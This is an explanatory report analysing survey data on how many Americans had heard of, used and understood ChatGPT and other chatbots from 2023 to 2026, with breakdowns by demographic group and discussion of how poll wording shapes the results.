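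| Group | Had heard of ChatGPT, January 2023 | Had heard of AI chatbots, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 57% | 95% |
| Aged 65 and over | 32% | 70% |
| Men | 57% | 90% |
| Women | 36% | 85% |
| Higher incomes | 63% | 96% |
| Lower incomes | 39% | 80% |

The gap between men and women shrank from 21 points to 5, and the gap between income groups from 24 to 16, but the age gap was 25 points in both polls. The share who had heard nothing fell from 43% to 5% among people under 30, and from 68% to 30% among those over 65. The comparison is approximate because YouGov questioned only about 200 people in each of these age groups, which gives the 2023 age gap a margin of error of around 11 points. The polls also define income groups differently. YouGov's are households under $50,000 and over $100,000, while Pew adjusts income for household size and local prices.

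Awareness of ChatGPT varied most by education in Pew's March 2023 survey. The share who had heard of it was 79% among people with a postgraduate degree, 71% among those with a bachelor's degree, 59% among those with some college education and 41% among those with a high school education or less. Most people in the least educated group had therefore not heard of ChatGPT, although a majority of the country had. By early 2025, majorities at every level of education and in every age group had heard of it.

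The same survey found that 78% of Asian Americans had heard of ChatGPT, compared with about 60% of White Americans and roughly half of Black and Hispanic Americans. In 2026, 68% of Asian Americans had heard a lot about chatbots, while no other group exceeded 44%. Gottfried and colleagues report that the difference remains after accounting for gender, age, income and education. But Pew interviews Asian Americans only in English, so the figures leave out recent immigrants who do not speak it.

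Use of ChatGPT varies more by age than awareness does. According to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT*, 33% of people under 30 had used it in July 2023, 43% in early 2024, 58% in early 2025 and 61% in February 2026. Among people over 65, the figures were 4%, 6%, 10% and 19%. Half of those aged 30 to 49 had used it by early 2026. Growth has slowed among the young and picked up among older people, so the gap between age groups may be starting to narrow.

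Men and women now use ChatGPT in equal numbers. In 2024, men were 11 points more likely than women to use chatbots, but by 2026, 50% of men and 47% of women used them. Men still use them more often (27% use them daily, compared with 20% of women) and are more likely to say they have heard a lot about them. Use still differs widely by income and education. In 2026, 66% of people with higher incomes used chatbots, compared with 41% of those with lower incomes. In 2025, about half of college graduates had used ChatGPT, compared with 18% of those with a high school education or less.

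### Other countries

These polls all covered only the United States, and their dates do not apply to other countries. ChatGPT had a large American audience early on, and most of the companies in the news about it were American. Use has been much lower worldwide. Chatterji and colleagues found that 10% of the world's adults were using ChatGPT in July 2025, whereas 34% of American adults had tried it several months earlier. The real difference is smaller than it looks, because the 10% includes only people active in a given week, while the 34% includes everyone who had ever used it.

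Many people can have heard of a product even if few have used it. In March 2023, four times as many Americans had heard of ChatGPT as had used it. The ratio in another country could be higher or lower, depending on internet access, language and local news. Only a national poll can show when people in a particular country had heard of ChatGPT.

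## Knowing the name and knowing the technology

At least about half of the Americans who had heard of ChatGPT by May 2023 did not know how it produces its answers. Polls on whether people have heard of a product don't measure this knowledge. Surveys that use the term "large language model" don't reliably measure it either, because pollsters usually explain the term or give examples. Tests with right answers are better evidence, and they suggest that most people know what chatbots do, that only a minority know how they work, and that regular users don't clearly know more than anyone else.

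### What pollsters told people first

In March 2023, Pew Research Center asked about ChatGPT, not about chatbots or LLMs, and found that 58% of respondents had heard of it. The survey did not measure how many of that 58% knew that similar programs existed, or how many of the other 42% knew of such programs but not of ChatGPT.

The answers don't even show whether people knew that ChatGPT writes text, because Pew's question described it as "an artificial intelligence (AI) program used to create text" (Pew Research Center, 2024). Marist Poll told its respondents that AI programs are designed to learn tasks that people typically do, and that ChatGPT is one such program. These descriptions help people who know the program but are unsure of its name. They also give everyone else enough information to feel that it sounds familiar.

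### Surveys of "large language models"

*Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025), a report by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found in January 2025 that 52% of American adults used large language models. The center asked 939 members of a panel recruited as a probability sample. The question gave two other names for the technology, "LLMs" and "generative AI", and listed ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot as examples.

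Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes but has never come across the phrase "large language model" would say no if asked only whether they use one. They would say yes to the Elon question because it names ChatGPT. The 52% therefore measures use and doesn't show how many people knew the term. Some of the people in that 52% may not have used a language model at all, since "generative AI" also covers programs that make pictures.

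In the Elon survey, 72% of LLM users used ChatGPT, or about 37% of all adults, which is close to the 34% Pew found a few weeks later. Elon's figure of 52% for all LLMs looks high, because Pew Research Center (2026) found that only about half of adults used chatbots a year later, after further growth. Elon's broader wording probably explains much of the difference.

The 52% figure may also be too low. Rainie (2025), the centre's director, points out that companies have built language models into email, messaging and social media, so people may use them without knowing it.

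Some respondents seem to have been unsure what the term covered. Among LLM users, 42% said they used "specialized language models" for computer programming. But when the centre asked roughly half of these users which tasks they used LLMs for, only 23% chose writing or checking code. The gap is much larger than the margins of error. It seems likely that many people were thinking of ChatGPT when they gave the first set of answers, although Rainie takes those answers as evidence of explosive growth in specialised models.

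Giving respondents a full definition changes the answers further. In a survey in the summer of 2023, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*) told respondents at the start that large language models are AI algorithms that "recognize, summarize, and generate text" after training on massive datasets. Everyone was therefore answering about roughly the same thing. But nobody who finished the survey was still unfamiliar with the term, so the later answers describe what people think after hearing an explanation.

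### The words people use unprompted

Student essays avoid this problem because no pollster supplies the terms. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues, 2025) examines 56,878 essays from a free online course on the ethics of AI run by the University of Helsinki. The table gives the average frequency of some terms per million words and punctuation marks.

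| Term | November 2020 until ChatGPT's launch | December 2023 to October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 64 | 193 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 59 |
| LLM | 14 | 40 |
| Generative AI | 0.7 | 39 |
| Language model | 3 | 19 |

All five terms became more common, but even "ChatGPT" appeared only about once in every 70 or 80 essays. Although the essay writers had chosen to take a course about AI, they still used the everyday word "chatbot" far more often than "LLM" and "language model" combined. The general public presumably uses the technical terms less.

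The later essays are also less reliable evidence of what students knew, because some students were probably handing in text that ChatGPT had written. The average length of the essays jumped around March 2023, and words that chatbots tend to overuse, such as "delve" and "foster", became about ten times as frequent. The early figure for "LLM" is doubtful because the letters also stand for a master's degree in law.

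### Knowing where AI is at work

Pew tested Americans' knowledge of everyday AI in December 2022, in the same survey that provides the baseline for awareness of AI (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023, *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*). Each of six questions asked respondents to pick which of four options uses AI, or to answer "not sure". In one question, the correct answer was a fitness tracker, and the other options were a thermometer, a home COVID-19 test and a device that measures oxygen in the blood.

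| Use of AI | Chose it correctly |
|---|---|
| Fitness trackers that analyse exercise and sleep | 68% |
| Customer service chatbots | 65% |
| Product recommendations from past purchases | 64% |
| Security cameras that recognise faces | 62% |
| Music playlist recommendations | 57% |
| Sorting email as spam | 51% |

Only 30% got all six right, while 31% got two or fewer. The knowledge was concentrated in the same people. If getting one question right had made no difference to the chance of getting another right, the share with a perfect score would have been

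0.68 × 0.65 × 0.64 × 0.62 × 0.57 × 0.51 ≈ 5%.

Six times as many people managed it. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 53% got everything right, compared with 14% of those with a high school education or less.

People who had heard more about AI were more likely to identify all six examples of common AI uses, but even among those who said they had heard a lot, only 47% did. The figure was 29% for those who had heard a little and 4% for those who had heard nothing.

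The test has little to do with language models. Most customer service chatbots in 2022 did not use language models, and a person could have scored six out of six without knowing that a computer could write an essay.

### Knowing how a chatbot answers

*What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech* (Sidoti and Vogels, 2023) reports a May 2023 Pew survey of 5,101 adults. In it, 32% knew that LLMs such as ChatGPT produce answers from word patterns learned from internet text, 15% chose a wrong answer, and 53% were not sure. By comparison, 80% knew that Elon Musk was running Tesla and Twitter that April.

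Some of the 32% who answered correctly must have guessed. If the question had four options, as in the December test, and guesses were spread evenly among them, then 15% guessed wrong and another 5% guessed right. About 27% would then have known the answer.

By comparison, 58% of people had heard of ChatGPT in March and 72% in July. Even if everyone who answered correctly had heard of it, they would make up between 44% and 55% of the people who had, and the rest knew the name but not how the program works.

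Less educated people were less likely to have heard of ChatGPT, and those who had heard of it were less likely to understand it. Among people with a high school education or less, 41% had heard of ChatGPT in March and 17% answered correctly in May, so at most about four in ten of those who knew the name also knew how it worked. The same calculation gives about two thirds for college graduates.

Younger people and men were also more likely to answer correctly. Among people under 30, 45% did so, compared with 15% of those aged 65 and over. Among men, 41% did, compared with 23% of women. The gap between men and women may partly reflect a difference in willingness to guess, since Kennedy and colleagues note that women choose "not sure" more often in tests of this kind.

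The most detailed later test is the August 2025 survey that Mishra analysed, using data published by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. It shows a steep drop from knowing what chatbots do to knowing how they do it:

- 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions with it.
- 51% picked the right meaning of "hallucination", the term for a chatbot making things up. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI was creating images in its mind.
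- 39% knew that AI systems learn to write from huge amounts of text. A third thought programmers had written down rules for writing.
- 28% knew that a chatbot answers by "guessing what words should come next". More people, 45%, thought it was looking up the exact answer in a database.

The last result is even weaker than it looks. The other two options were a script of ready-made replies (21%) and a human writing each answer (6%). The four shares add up to 100%, so no one was counted as unsure. Random guessing would have produced 25% correct answers. With a margin of error of 3.2 points, the public as a whole did not do clearly better than that, although some individuals certainly knew the answer.

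The database answer was also somewhat reasonable. By 2025 several chatbots could search the web and link to the pages they had used. Someone who had seen this might well have chosen "looking up", even if they knew that the program then composes the reply itself.

The hallucination question tested whether people knew the meaning of a word, though Mishra reads the result as showing that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. In the Elon survey, 23% of LLM users said they had made a significant mistake or a bad decision by relying on wrong information from an LLM. These people had learned that chatbots can be wrong, whether or not they knew the term "hallucination".

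### Beliefs about AI minds

Unusually, the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asked Americans the same questions before and after ChatGPT's launch. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 1,232 adults in November and December 2021 and a new sample of 1,169 in April and May 2023. The summer 2023 survey that defined large language models was a supplement with 1,099 people. The researchers recruited respondents from commercial panels, matched them to the census by age, sex, income and other characteristics, and removed anyone who failed an attention check.

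Respondents rated to what extent current AI has certain mental abilities, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The supplement included the same question about LLMs.

| Ability | AI, late 2021 | AI, spring 2023 | LLMs, summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 62.7 | 67.1 | 57.7 |
| Being rational | 51.4 | 53.8 | 48.0 |
| Experiencing emotions | 34.3 | 36.8 | 32.7 |
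| Having feelings | 33.7 | 36.5 | 31.9 |

All four ratings for AI rose slightly. Anthis and colleagues found each rise statistically significant, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Answers to a separate set of questions, on whether computers have minds of their own and robots are conscious, showed no significant change. Fear grew more, with the share who thought AI might harm them personally rising from 51% to 59%.

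The survey defined sentience as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences" and asked whether any existing AI had it. In spring 2023, 19% said yes, 42% said no and 39% were not sure. These results were not significantly different from those in 2021, even though the LaMDA story and ChatGPT both came in between. With samples of this size, a change of less than about three points would be hard to detect.

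Believing that some AI is sentient is weak evidence that a person doesn't understand it. In February 2022 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, tweeted that large neural networks might already be "slightly conscious", and few people knew more about how they worked. Someone who wrongly thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database would also have good reason to say that it is not sentient. The respondents may not have had chatbots in mind, because the survey's definition of "robots/AIs" ranged from problem-solving programs to virtual copies of human brains.

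The answers show how unsettled people's ideas were. In the same survey, 24% said AI could never be sentient, but only 10% said so when asked how many years it would take. The first question had a "not sure" option and the second did not. The ratings of LLMs are also hard to interpret, because several averages, such as 46 for awareness of their situation and 41 for self-awareness, are near the middle of the scale, where people without an opinion might put their answer.

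### Whether using a chatbot teaches people what it is

One view is that people learn what the technology is by using it. They see that ChatGPT composes text when they ask it for a poem, and they learn something about its limits when they catch it in an error. In the August 2025 data, frequent users were more likely than non-users to know that AI systems learn from large amounts of text.

Other results in those data suggest the opposite. Only 27% of regular users knew that chatbots predict words, compared with 28% of everyone, and 44% of regular users believed the database explanation. Slightly fewer users than non-users knew what hallucination means (49% compared with 52%). These differences are too small to show that users know less, and sampling error could hide a modest advantage for users, since the sample probably included only about 700 regular users. But chatbot users are younger and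 better educated than non-users, and such people do better on this kind of test, so users should have scored higher even if using a chatbot had taught them nothing.

Using LLMs might teach people little about how the programs work because a person types a question and gets an answer, much as with a search engine, and nothing on the screen shows that the program is making predictions. In the Elon survey, 68% of LLM users said they used the models to find facts quickly, "like a search engine". Half thought the models were smarter than themselves, and 56% rated themselves only slightly skilled or not skilled at all at using them.

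In data from December 2022, Kennedy and colleagues found that 44% of people with high scores said they interacted with AI several times a day or more, compared with 12% of those with low scores. This gap is weaker evidence for learning by use than it seems, because knowledge may have raised reported use instead. Nearly everyone with an email account has a spam filter, and someone who knows that it uses AI will report more contact with AI than someone who doesn't, even if their days are identical.

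The evidence better fits the view that the name spread while understanding lagged. Between March 2023 and early 2025, the share of American adults who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 58% to 80%, and the share who had used it more than doubled. The share who knew how chatbots produce answers was 32% in May 2023 and 28% in August 2025. Those two tests had different wording, samples and answer options, so they don't prove that understanding stood still, but nobody has yet shown an increase. However, understanding of what chatbots do, as opposed to how they do it, was nearly universal by 2025.

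Pollsters could learn more by repeating the May 2023 question word for word. Many still ask only whether people have heard of AI or used it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, found early that year that 4% of adults had heard nothing about AI and 16% had not used it in the past month, but its survey had no knowledge questions.

Repeating a question would show whether understanding was growing, but not whether chatbot use was the reason. To find that out, researchers would have to test the same people before and after they started using a chatbot. Better still, they could take a group of non-users, give a randomly chosen half a reason to use one for a few months, and then test everyone.

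To measure recognition of the term "large language model", a survey needs to ask about it separately, before giving any examples or definition. Pauketat and colleagues used a suitable method when they asked whether people had heard of ChatGPT, GPT-4, "a neural network" and "a transformer" in the context of AI, and mixed in three invented terms, including "a singular classifier". Adding "a large language model" to such a list would show how many people know the term and roughly how many only claim to.
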